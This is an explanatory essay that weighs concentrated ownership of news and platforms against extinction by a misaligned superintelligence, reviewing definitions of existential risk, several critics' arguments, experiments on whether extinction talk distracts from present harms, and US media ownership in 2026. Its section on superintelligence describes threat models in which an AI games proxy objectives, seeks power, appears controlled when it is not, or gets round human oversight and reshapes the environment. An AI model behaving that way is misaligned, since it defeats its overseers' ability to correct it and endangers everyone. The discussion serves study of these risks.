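# Concentrated Control of Information and Extinction by Superintelligence: Which Is the Greater Risk?

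## What are the two risks, and what counts as catastrophic?

Information control is the power to decide what large numbers of people see, hear or cannot find out. People exercise it by owning news companies and online platforms, editing what these carry, setting the rules for ranking it, or pressuring the people who do the editing and ranking. Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Critics of concentrated ownership fear that a few very rich people, sometimes working with a government, can take control of public affairs away from the public. Many AI researchers fear that a superintelligent system could escape human control and kill everyone. Some writers argue that concentrated ownership should take priority because it is the nearer and more certain danger.

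Whether these writers are right depends partly on evidence and partly on what "catastrophe" and "nearer" mean, since people in this dispute often use them differently.

### From owning the channels to losing control of government

The argument about information starts with a concentrated owner, meaning a person, family or company that controls a large share of a population's news or platform use. Counting outlets is a poor way to measure that share. If an owner has three of a country's thirty outlets, but people spend half their news time with those three, the owner has 10 per cent of the outlets but an attention share of 50 per cent. Attention share is the fraction of people's total news consumption that goes to one owner's outlets.

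Such an owner can drop a story, promote a friendly candidate, or push a critic's posts so far down a feed that hardly anyone sees them. Readers then judge their government from a slanted sample of the facts. Voters can punish a corrupt minister only if they hear of the corruption, so the slant weakens elections and public pressure, the ordinary means of correcting a government. Politicians notice who controls coverage and start to offer policy in exchange for it. If this goes far enough, the country becomes an oligarchy, in which a small number of very rich people rule or have decisive political influence.

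Any of these steps can fail. The owner may care only about profit, readers may not believe what they read, and a rival may print the missing story. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe a case in which only some of the steps happened. In February 2021 the Australian government proposed a law to make Facebook and Google pay for the news they distribute. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the parties reached an agreement. The two companies had used their control over what Australians could see to pressure an elected government, but Australians could still vote that government out.

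### Who holds the controls

Who the controller is matters a good deal. An independent private owner can defy a government, as Facebook did, but usually cannot jail a journalist or close a competitor. Other owners depend on the government for a licence, a loan, state advertising or sometimes their own safety. If a builder who lives off motorway contracts buys a television station, the ministry never has to send the newsroom an order, because the builder knows that a hostile broadcast would put those contracts at risk. This is an example of media capture, in which news outlets serve a government or private interest in exchange for money, favours or safety.

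Under direct state control, a ministry or ruling party runs the outlets, appoints the editors and often bans or blocks all other outlets. Some governments of this kind rule by terror. An informational autocracy keeps power mainly by manipulating information, with little open violence. It can work through media owners who depend on it as well as a state broadcaster.

The evidence on information control comes from all of these arrangements, and findings from one do not easily apply to another. If a state radio monopoly helped to bring about a massacre, we can infer little from that about a newspaper owner with ten competitors. A government that owned every channel might change many votes even if a partisan channel in a free market changes few. This holds whether the owner or the government is on the left or the right.

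### From capable AI to human death

The argument about superintelligence starts from the premise that developers are building ever more capable AI systems without being able to specify exactly what those systems should aim at. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes several ways misalignment could arise and become dangerous. A system may push a flawed objective to an extreme (proxy gaming), or its goals may drift as its surroundings change. A capable system may also have reason to seek power, because power is useful for many goals, and it may appear to be under control when it is not.

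In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early example in which people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. Without any hatred of people, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), gives a less exotic example, in which a highly capable system treats human oversight as an obstacle, gets round it, and then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale with no regard for whether humans survive.

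In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord compared our position with superintelligence to that of chimpanzees with humans. Chimpanzees are clever, but their fate rests with humans, who got the upper hand through mental abilities, not physical ones. The analogy makes it plausible that people could lose control, but it does not settle the matter, since chimpanzees did not design us and could not inspect us beforehand. Showing that loss of control would kill everyone requires a separate argument. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a catastrophe that ends the species has to reach virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they live in. He also notes that many leading researchers consider extinction by AI highly unlikely.

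AI can play a part in both risks. Hendrycks and his co-authors list propaganda, censorship and surveillance among the malicious uses of AI. An owner who used AI to flood a country with lies would be getting what he wanted from it, whereas under misalignment nobody does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse from misalignment along these lines and adds systemic risks, which arise from the way AI changes a whole society without any single system misbehaving. These include power concentration, the gathering of economic, political or military power in very few hands.

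### Catastrophic, existential, extinction

Catastrophic risk is the loosest of the terms. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use it for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, and include worldwide tyrannies as possible examples. They count an event that causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage. They deliberately leave the definition vague between those points. Their list of past global catastrophes includes the Black Death, both world wars, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, the Nazi genocides and Stalinist totalitarianism.

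ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the Global Challenges Foundation, which sets the threshold at the death of 10 per cent of the world's population. With about eight billion people alive, that is about eighty times Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper figure, and the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, would fall short of it. Grey and Segerie also use roughly 10 per cent, but they count people affected rather than people killed, which lets them include AI surveillance of hundreds of millions. The difference matters for this comparison because, if only deaths count, a captured press that kills nobody can never be a catastrophe, however badly it ruins a country's politics. A workable minimum is the chance of very large harm, such as a million or more deaths, though surveys of experts set their own thresholds.

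Existential risk is a narrower idea. Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly), with probability as a third dimension. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning they would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Tyranny meets the second half of that definition only if it does permanent damage to humanity's potential. In Bostrom's scheme, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be a global but endurable disaster, because humanity could recover from it even if the persecuted peoples never did. A permanent, repressive world government would be an existential disaster even with billions of people still alive.

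In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord similarly divides existential catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses a thought experiment to show why extinction alone is too narrow a test for catastrophe. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. Although the eruption causes the extinction, most of the loss happened when the regime took over.

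Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the case so that humanity has a slight chance of escape. It is unclear whether this meets Bostrom's definition, because the loss may or may not be permanent. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. As an invented example, suppose a free future is worth 100 and life under the regime is worth nothing. If the regime arrives and leaves a 5 per cent chance of escape, expected value drops from 100 to 5. If that chance later disappears, expected value drops to 0, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count two existential catastrophes.

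The philosopher Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that somebody living just after a worldwide takeover could not be certain it was permanent. People who call a regime built on captured media an existential threat are therefore forecasting how long it will last and how far it will spread.

Extinction risk is the chance that every human being dies. It nearly always counts as existential risk, but Greaves notes an exception. If other intelligent and sentient beings, perhaps of our own making, replaced humans and lived well, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, though the deaths would still matter to most people.

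| Outcome | Catastrophic? | Existential? | Extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country's press serves its rulers for ten years without mass deaths; the opposition then wins an election | No, on a threshold of deaths | No | No |
| The 1918 influenza pandemic | Yes at 10 million deaths; no at 10 per cent of humanity | No | No |
| A world tyranny that falls after ten years | Yes | No | No |
| A world tyranny with a slight chance of escape | Yes | Unclear for Bostrom; yes for Cotton-Barratt and Ord | No |
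| A permanent world tyranny | Yes | Yes | No |
| A misaligned superintelligence kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Lock-in and risk factors

The permanent tyranny in the table differs from the ten-year one because it involves lock-in, which means that people living under a political or social order can no longer change it. Bostrom thought that advanced surveillance or mind control might one day make a world government secure against insurrection. He also thought AI itself could lead to lock-in. If a small group controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals, the world afterwards might reflect only that group's peculiar values. Lock-in can also happen in a single country, but then outsiders may still bring the regime down, and the rest of humanity keeps its prospects.

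Information control might also be a risk factor for extinction, meaning a condition that causes no catastrophe alone but makes other catastrophes more likely or worse. Ord's main example is war between great powers. Its contribution is the difference between the existential risk humanity faces over the coming century and the risk it would face if no such war happened. In his interview with Fitch, Ord guessed that perhaps a tenth of the risk would disappear without such a war. For illustration, a total risk of 10 per cent would fall to 9 per cent. He also thinks climate change matters more as a risk factor than as a direct threat to the species.

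Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen extend the idea to AI systems that already existed when they wrote. They propose that such systems raise existential risk by shifting power among states, companies and citizens, and by degrading the information people rely on. This is a hypothesis, and they map its causal routes without quantifying any of them. If they are right, the two risks overlap, because part of the harm from information control would be a higher chance of extinction.

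### Four meanings of "more immediate"

The two risks should be compared at the same stage. Biased news coverage is an early stage of information control, comparable to the early examples Grey and Segerie report of existing AI systems that satisfy their instructions while defeating the purpose of those instructions. Extinction is comparable to a permanent world tyranny. The claim that information control is the more immediate threat may simply mean that it is already happening, since owners slant the news today and no superintelligence has killed anyone. That compares an early stage of one risk with the final stage of the other.

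Someone else may mean that the severe harm is likely to begin sooner. A process already under way may take a long time to do its worst damage. Bostrom and Cirkovic give the example of greenhouse gases, which were accumulating as they wrote, though the global catastrophe they feared was many decades away or more. But a machine that nobody has built yet could arrive and do its damage within a few years.

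"More immediate" can also mean more probable, but a claim about probability needs both a period and a threshold of severity. Some government will almost certainly capture its press in the next ten years, but it is much less certain that a world tyranny will become permanent in that time. A risk that would arrive sooner is also not necessarily more likely. A person might think that superintelligence will come within a decade if it comes at all, and still doubt that it will come. There is better evidence about media capture, which has happened often enough for researchers to count cases, than about extinction by AI or permanent global tyranny, neither of which has happened. Bostrom and Cirkovic concede that nobody can firmly establish the probability of a global totalitarian regime before the end of the century, and that such estimates rest largely on analogy and subjective judgement.

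Lastly, the phrase may mean more urgent to act on, which depends on how long a remedy takes and whether a second attempt is possible. If an asteroid were due in thirty years and deflecting it took twenty-five, the work would have to start almost at once, even though the impact was decades away. Bostrom argues that trial and error fails for existential risks because nobody gets to learn from the error. Those who fear concentrated owners reply that waiting is harmful there too, because control of information weakens the means of correcting it. They also make the distraction argument, that warnings about extinction draw attention and resources away from present harms.

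How to weigh the size of a harm against its likelihood is a moral question, and the answer depends partly on how much one values people not yet born. In practice, a precaution against one risk can also create new hazards and increase the total risk, as Bostrom and Cirkovic warn. For instance, a government that took sole control of advanced AI to prevent extinction would also gain a powerful tool for censorship.

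## Why do some say that information owners are the more urgent threat?

Writers who fear concentrated owners rarely lay out their case as a formal argument, and most of them make only part of it. Assembled from their separate texts, it has five premises:

1. A few people own the channels through which most of the public gets its news.
2. Those people use the channels to protect their own wealth and power.
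3. This changes what the public believes by enough to weaken elections and the other means of correcting a government.
4. When a society loses its means of correction, every large threat to it grows.
5. Superintelligence will arrive later than this damage, or is less certain to arrive at all.

The conclusion is that control of information deserves attention before superintelligence. Premises 1 to 3 describe events inside a single country. Premise 4 extends the problem to the whole world by linking slanted news to nuclear war and pandemics, and premise 5 makes the comparison with AI. A reader could accept the first four and still think superintelligence deserves attention first, perhaps because they believe it will come within a few years and nobody will get a second chance.

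### Why owners would want control

In *A toxic combo*, an essay from late 2025, the former US labour secretary Robert Reich describes a motive for owning news outlets. When a few people hold vast wealth, they may reasonably fear that the majority will vote to tax it away. Reich thinks owning a share of the country's news outlets lets a billionaire "hedge against democracy" more reliably than giving money to a friendly party, because the owner can keep out criticism of the very rich and discourage talk of a wealth tax.

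Most of Reich's examples, though, show owners who have reason to fear a president. Jeff Bezos, who owns the Washington Post, stopped the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris in 2024. Reich attributes this to Donald Trump's power to hurt Bezos's other businesses with antitrust cases and import rules, or enrich them with government contracts. Paramount, which owns CBS, settled a lawsuit from Trump that Reich calls frivolous, and the federal regulator then approved the company's $8 billion merger with Skydance Media. Dropping an endorsement to protect one's contracts is media capture, in which the government has more power than the owner. Reich doesn't separate this from owners hedging against voters, which leads towards oligarchy, although the two problems call for different remedies. His owners all please a Republican president, but an owner who wanted contracts from a left-wing government would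 have the same reasons to please it.

Reich admits that nobody can know how much criticism these owners have suppressed. His firmest evidence is two small, easily checked omissions by the Post's editorial board. The board defended Trump's demolition of the White House East Wing to make room for a ballroom without disclosing that Amazon, which Bezos founded, was helping to pay for it. It also applauded a plan for small nuclear reactors without mentioning Bezos's stake in a company that develops them. These cases support premise 2, but they don't show that any reader changed her mind, which premise 3 requires.

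*Media Capture*, a March 2026 report by the US campaign group MediaJustice, argues that technology companies can influence the news without owning it. Hundreds of newsrooms take money from Google and Meta through grants or partnership deals. MediaJustice says Google killed a Californian bill that would have replaced these voluntary payments with a compulsory tax. News Corp, which owns several large newspapers, signed a $250 million deal to license its content to OpenAI. MediaJustice compares this with the 1960s, when newspapers were slow to report the dangers of smoking because cigarette companies were their biggest advertisers. It expects newsrooms that depend on technology money to be similarly slow to investigate technology companies, and it fears most for outlets that serve communities of colour, which have thinner margins and fewer other sources of income. This is a reasonable inference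 from incentives, but the News Corp deal alone cannot prove it, since News Corp has also sued another AI company, Perplexity.

Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, uses the term "information oligarchs" for platform owners such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and Fortune (2023) quoted her calling their power "fundamentally intolerable". Elsewhere she describes platforms as blind by design, because their systems cannot distinguish sound information from corrupt information and spread both. If she is right, premise 2 is stronger than the argument needs, since an owner with no political aims could still degrade what the public knows by running a feed that rewards whatever holds attention. She adds that these owners are increasingly eager to challenge elected officials for the power to govern.

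### A version that does not depend on persuasion

All of these writers' arguments depend on premise 3, and the evidence on how far owners can move opinions and votes is disputed. Some critics of the AI industry avoid this problem because they see the danger in economic power instead.

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI is above all a means of concentrating power in a handful of technology companies, whether or not the technology works well. The companies that own the data centres profit from building them even if the AI business disappoints. Tech Policy Press' *What happens when superintelligence doesn't appear in a few months* argues that if superintelligence fails to arrive, society will already have spent heavily on a polluting power grid, cut its safety nets and let wealth concentrate in fewer hands.

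Concentrated control of information does harm whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, so that harm is the safer prediction. Extinction could still be the greater danger, and it calls for precautions even though it is less certain.

AI Now also calls the power of these companies inflated and open to disruption. It cites a shift in public opinion and the US government's success in proving that Google holds an illegal monopoly in search. If courts and voters can still challenge these companies, the means of correction still work, at least in the United States.

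In the June 2026 essay *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, describes how those companies might gain power over the public. He assumes that AI works as its makers intend and raises living standards. Roughly, he argues that companies buy AI to replace workers, who then lose their leverage over employers and come to depend on the AI companies for "goodies", meaning cheap goods, services and perhaps some basic needs. When those companies quarrel with the government, the public sides with its provider. The companies can also punish critics in ways the US government cannot, because the constitution protects an unemployed person's benefits from political retaliation but doesn't protect gifts from a private company.

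Butterick's historical parallel is the oil state. A government funded by oil revenue has less need to tax its citizens and so less need to answer to them. Venezuela was a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s. Hugo Chávez then spent oil money on social programmes and used the popularity they brought him to end term limits and take control of the courts. Norway also struck oil, but it prepared for decades and remained a robust democracy. He thinks even Norway suffered some damage, such as looser public finances, but its example suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the institutions a country has when the money arrives.

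Butterick claims that this slow corrosion is more likely than extinction because it needs no malicious person and no malfunctioning machine. He compares literal extinction to a lightning strike and the corrosion to a cancer. Each added condition does make a story less likely, but his own story has conditions too. AI must replace labour on a large scale, governments must fail to tax the proceeds, and the people who lose out must fail to organise. If, purely for illustration, these were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all three would be about one in three. He may still be right that the corrosion is more likely, but he can't show it by counting the conditions on only one side.

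### "The crisis beneath all crises"

The best-known defender of Premise 4 is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. On 27 January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself, from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Ressa gave the keynote address, and in a statement released by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) she called the present state of information "the crisis beneath all crises". She argues that without facts people have no shared truth, without shared truth they do not trust each other, and without trust they cannot cooperate against nuclear weapons, climate collapse or the risks of AI.

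404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026) quotes more of the address. Ressa compares shared reality to a computer's operating system and says platforms corrupted it deliberately, for profit. She also warns of a fusion between governments and "the tech oligarchy".

She argues that bad information should be fixed first, and she counts the risks of AI among the problems it leaves unsolved. She does not say that bad information will kill more people than a superintelligence, so someone who thinks superintelligence is the greatest danger could still agree with her.

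The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) makes a more guarded claim than the Bulletin's guest speaker. The Bulletin expects AI-enabled distortion of information to remain an important obstacle to dealing with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It adds that many platforms are retreating from moderation and are reluctant to challenge politicians in office for fear of retaliation. The text also discusses the use of AI in nuclear command and in designing new pathogens, and it does not rank information disorder above either.

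Ressa holds that people must rebuild a shared reality before they can address any threat. History offers some evidence against this. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties in 1972 and 1987, although the Soviet state controlled its press throughout and the two publics shared very few facts. It is much more plausible that badly informed publics make cooperation between governments harder, but not impossible.

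Joseph Cirincione, a nuclear policy expert, told 404 Media that the biggest change in nuclear risk over the past decade is that authoritarian leaders now run seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. Fewer people around such a leader can refuse a reckless order, so failing political checks might increase the risk of nuclear war. But Cirincione also complains that a US president can launch nuclear weapons without anyone's consent, a power that does not come from a captured press.

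Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen regard existing AI systems as a possible risk factor, but they say AI could also help people address existential risks.

Premise 4 is also in tension with premise 5. Even if control of information makes extinction by AI more likely, the risk it adds cannot exceed the total chance of extinction by AI, so a person who thinks that chance is negligible gets almost no support from this part of premise 4. The effect of a captured press on AI policy should most trouble people who already take superintelligence seriously. A sceptic has to rest the case on nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and the political harm itself.

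### Sooner, likelier or worse?

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, makes the plainest claim that this threat comes sooner. As warnings of extinction spread in 2023, she said in an interview relayed by OODA Loop that "Ghost stories are contagious". In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) quotes her telling a Lisbon conference in November 2025 that AI is "already killing us today". Her examples include lost jobs, false information and the concentration of power. El Louadi attributes a similar view to Zuboff.

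El Louadi, a management scholar at the University of Tunis, sets out this argument in a table of risks. He places "observable" risks, including power concentration, at the upper level, and marks power concentration as ongoing, measured and hard to treat. He places "speculative" risks, such as misaligned superintelligence, at the lower level, and marks misaligned superintelligence as hypothetical and at least five to ten years away. He therefore claims that power concentration is both a sooner and a likelier threat than misaligned superintelligence.

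A harm can be probable without being well documented. Extinction can happen only once, and no survivor would be left to document it. El Louadi answers that the early signs are missing too. Sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines would improve themselves in a runaway process, El Louadi finds no case of sustained self-improvement, and he thinks that so long an absence should lower our estimate of the danger. The form of this argument is sound, but his record stops in November 2025. AI has since taken on a growing share of the leading laboratories' own research, so the absence is less striking than it was when he wrote.

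In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, claims that information owners are both the more immediate and the greater threat. He contrasts the actual suffering of warehouse workers and content moderators with a superintelligence that remains theoretical, and calls the neglect of present institutions "the larger risk". His main argument is that talk of superintelligence is "a strategy for power". He says the heads of AI companies warn that superintelligence could destroy humanity, present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it, and ask for huge investment, light regulation and control over the decisions. In his view, the prospect of extinction makes public debate seem like a luxury.

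O'Sullivan supports this with the events at OpenAI in November 2023. The board tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and Altman came back while board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company cared more about profit than about saving humanity. He may be right, but people who fear extinction can cite the same events, because a board that was supposed to restrain an AI company was unable to do so.

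A warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true, so O'Sullivan needs an independent reason to think superintelligence is unlikely or distant. His reason is that forecasters have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. Those errors justify some doubt about any new date, but they don't show that superintelligence will never arrive. If it does arrive and kills everyone, it will have been a greater risk than the neglect of present institutions.

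| Writer | Whose power | Comparison with superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Reich | Billionaire owners of news outlets and platforms | None |
| MediaJustice | Technology billionaires who buy, fund or rank the news | None |
| Ressa | Platform owners allied with governments | Information needs repair first, because work on AI risk depends on it |
| AI Now Institute | AI and cloud companies | Sooner, and true even if AI disappoints |
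| Whittaker, as quoted by El Louadi | AI companies | Sooner |
| El Louadi | AI companies | Sooner and likelier |
| O’Sullivan | AI companies | Sooner and worse |
| Butterick | AI companies | Likelier |

Writers who focus on news owners don't compare them with superintelligence, and writers who do make such a comparison are mostly worried about AI companies. Anyone who says that media owners are a more urgent threat than superintelligence is therefore combining two bodies of work, and has to show that what critics say about an AI laboratory's power is also true of a television network's owner.

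### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Several of these writers go further and make the distraction argument, which says that the warnings themselves do damage. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument is about the effect of the warnings, so it could be right or wrong whether or not the danger is real.

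Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from its popular versions to test it. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw anything away from present harms.

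They judge the argument "largely unsupported", but concede that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development and so has a side in the dispute. Readers can still check each step of their reasoning, which holds up better for some parts of the argument than for others. Warnings might draw away the public's concern, lawmakers' time or funders' money, and each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

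**Public concern.** The best evidence is about ordinary people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

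As intended, the headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, they should also have lowered the ratings for immediate harms.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
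| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat anything under 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. Only one result points towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, but the result just missed significance. The larger third study did not find the same result, though it had no British participants, so it was not an exact repeat.

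In the third study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but rated the two about equally for impact. The equal impact ratings are odd if one takes extinction literally, which suggests some caution about what the scales measure. Still, the results count against the simple version of the distraction argument, in which a frightening story about the future makes people forget the present. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also gives reason to doubt it. The paper reports that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and attributes this partly to people's reluctance to think about death. Such campaigns are therefore unlikely to be diverting much attention from other concerns.

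One limit of these experiments is that participants can mark every danger as grave, because a high score for one leaves the others unchanged. A legislature with limited sitting days or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Reading a few headlines in one sitting is also a poor imitation of years of news coverage. And the immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss are ones like bias, misinformation and job losses, so they did not test whether stories about extinction make people care less about who owns the news.

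*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the questions of agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

The two sides disagree about what President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI shows. It dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, which Swoboda and colleagues take as evidence that politicians had not forgotten present harms. O'Sullivan agrees that the order mentions civil rights and labour, but points out that it reserved its strongest obligations for the largest models. Both descriptions are accurate. A law can name a harm without doing much about it, so counting the topics it mentions is a weak test of whether politicians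 are dealing with them. The Trump administration has since revoked the order.

Swoboda and colleagues also cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. In Britain, O'Sullivan objects that the government built a taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, around extreme and hypothetical risks. But according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

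These cases show that lawmakers did not abandon present harms, but not what they would have done with their time if nobody had mentioned extinction. None of the cases concerns media ownership. Supporting the distraction argument would require an example of a merger review or ownership rule that officials delayed because they were busy with superintelligence, and neither O'Sullivan nor El Louadi names one. The antitrust cases against Google and Meta went ahead in the same years as the extinction warnings.

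O'Sullivan's evidence is stronger on funding. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have put large sums into AI safety research, and he argues that young researchers go where the funding is. El Louadi also says that fear of superintelligence diverts funds, but he gives no figures.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that organisations working on AI ethics have continued to receive grants. They accept that private investment in generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. They also doubt that companies would frighten the public about their own product, since the tobacco and energy industries played down their risks. This argument is less convincing for AI, because a product powerful enough to frighten people may also attract investors. The continued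 grants rule out a collapse in funding, but they don't show how large the grants would otherwise have been. Only the donors' records could show whether money for AI safety was new or came out of the budget for present harms.

### Can the two concerns support each other?

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a 2025 blog post, argues that people who learn of one danger from AI seldom become calmer about the others. It quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of AI hype, who wrote that he had been wrong to think that concern about one danger distracts from others. He had changed his mind before Hoes and Gilardi published, and he now rejects the distraction argument about advocacy groups as well as about individual opinion. He thinks that since Biden's order, AI safety and AI ethics groups have often benefited from each other's efforts, though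 they are generally unwilling to work together.

The two camps sometimes want the same laws. O'Sullivan and people who fear extinction both want to require developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and both favour international limits on the most dangerous research. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, also take long-term risks seriously, but they want the debate to shift from superintelligence to holding companies accountable now.

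Hoes and Gilardi's main finding is that fear of extinction does not reduce concern about present harms. A reader who commented on the blog post noticed that this leaves open whether a focus on present harms reduces concern about extinction. The commenter thought this was a real danger, because a company that fixes each visible fault might win permission to keep building more powerful systems.

The post argues that efforts to reduce bias and to prevent extinction mostly complement each other, because work on one problem seldom makes the other worse. It makes an exception for centralised power and misalignment, because measures against one can worsen the other. If a government lets only two or three closely supervised companies build advanced AI, it has fewer projects to watch for a loss of control, but it also gives those companies an enormous advantage over everyone else. If it spreads the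 technology widely to prevent that, many more developers could build something that nobody can control.

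## How few people own the channels, and why does the number matter?

Premise 1 of the case against concentrated ownership is that there are only a few owners. This matters because an owner with a large audience can mislead more voters than an owner with a small one, and because a government that wants to keep the press quiet can bribe or intimidate three owners more easily than thirty.

### Who owns what in late 2026

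On 6 October 2026, Paramount Skydance completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery and took the name Skydance. The company already owned CBS News and now also owns CNN. David Ellison is its chairman and shares the post of chief executive with Ynon Kreiz.

Reports of the price differ by about $30 billion. *CNN now has a new owner* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives $81 billion. CBS News' *Paramount closes $110 billion deal to acquire Warner Bros. Discovery, creating Skydance* (2026) and *Paramount Skydance closes $111 billion Warner Bros. Discovery takeover* (2026) give higher figures. The lower figure is most likely what Warner's shareholders received for their shares, while the higher ones also include the company's debts.

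| Channel in the United States | Who controls it | Some of the controller's other interests |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News, CNN | David Ellison, through Skydance | Film studios, streaming |
| Fox News, Wall Street Journal | The Murdoch family | Newspapers in Britain and Australia |
| Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes in Meta | Advertising, AI |
| YouTube | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold most of the votes in Google's parent company | Search, advertising, AI |
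| X | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Rockets, satellites, AI, cars |
| TikTok's US business | A joint venture led by Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX | Cloud computing, investment |
| Washington Post | Jeff Bezos | Amazon, space launches |

Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. He merged it into his AI company, xAI, in March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. X therefore belongs to a company that earns much of its money from government contracts.

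TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, handed most of the US business to a joint venture in January 2026, after Congress passed a law to force a sale. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX took 15 per cent each, and ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. Oracle's co-founder and largest shareholder is Larry Ellison, David Ellison's father. Whether the Ellisons count as one owner of CBS, CNN and TikTok depends on the counting rule. *Where do people get their news?* (Kennedy and Prat, 2019) groups outlets under one owner only if that owner holds at least 25 per cent of each, so Oracle's stake would not count.

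The table is incomplete. Comcast owns NBC, Disney owns ABC, the Sulzberger family controls the New York Times, and the public radio network NPR has no private owner. Ownership of American news is concentrated, but no single person owns close to all of it.

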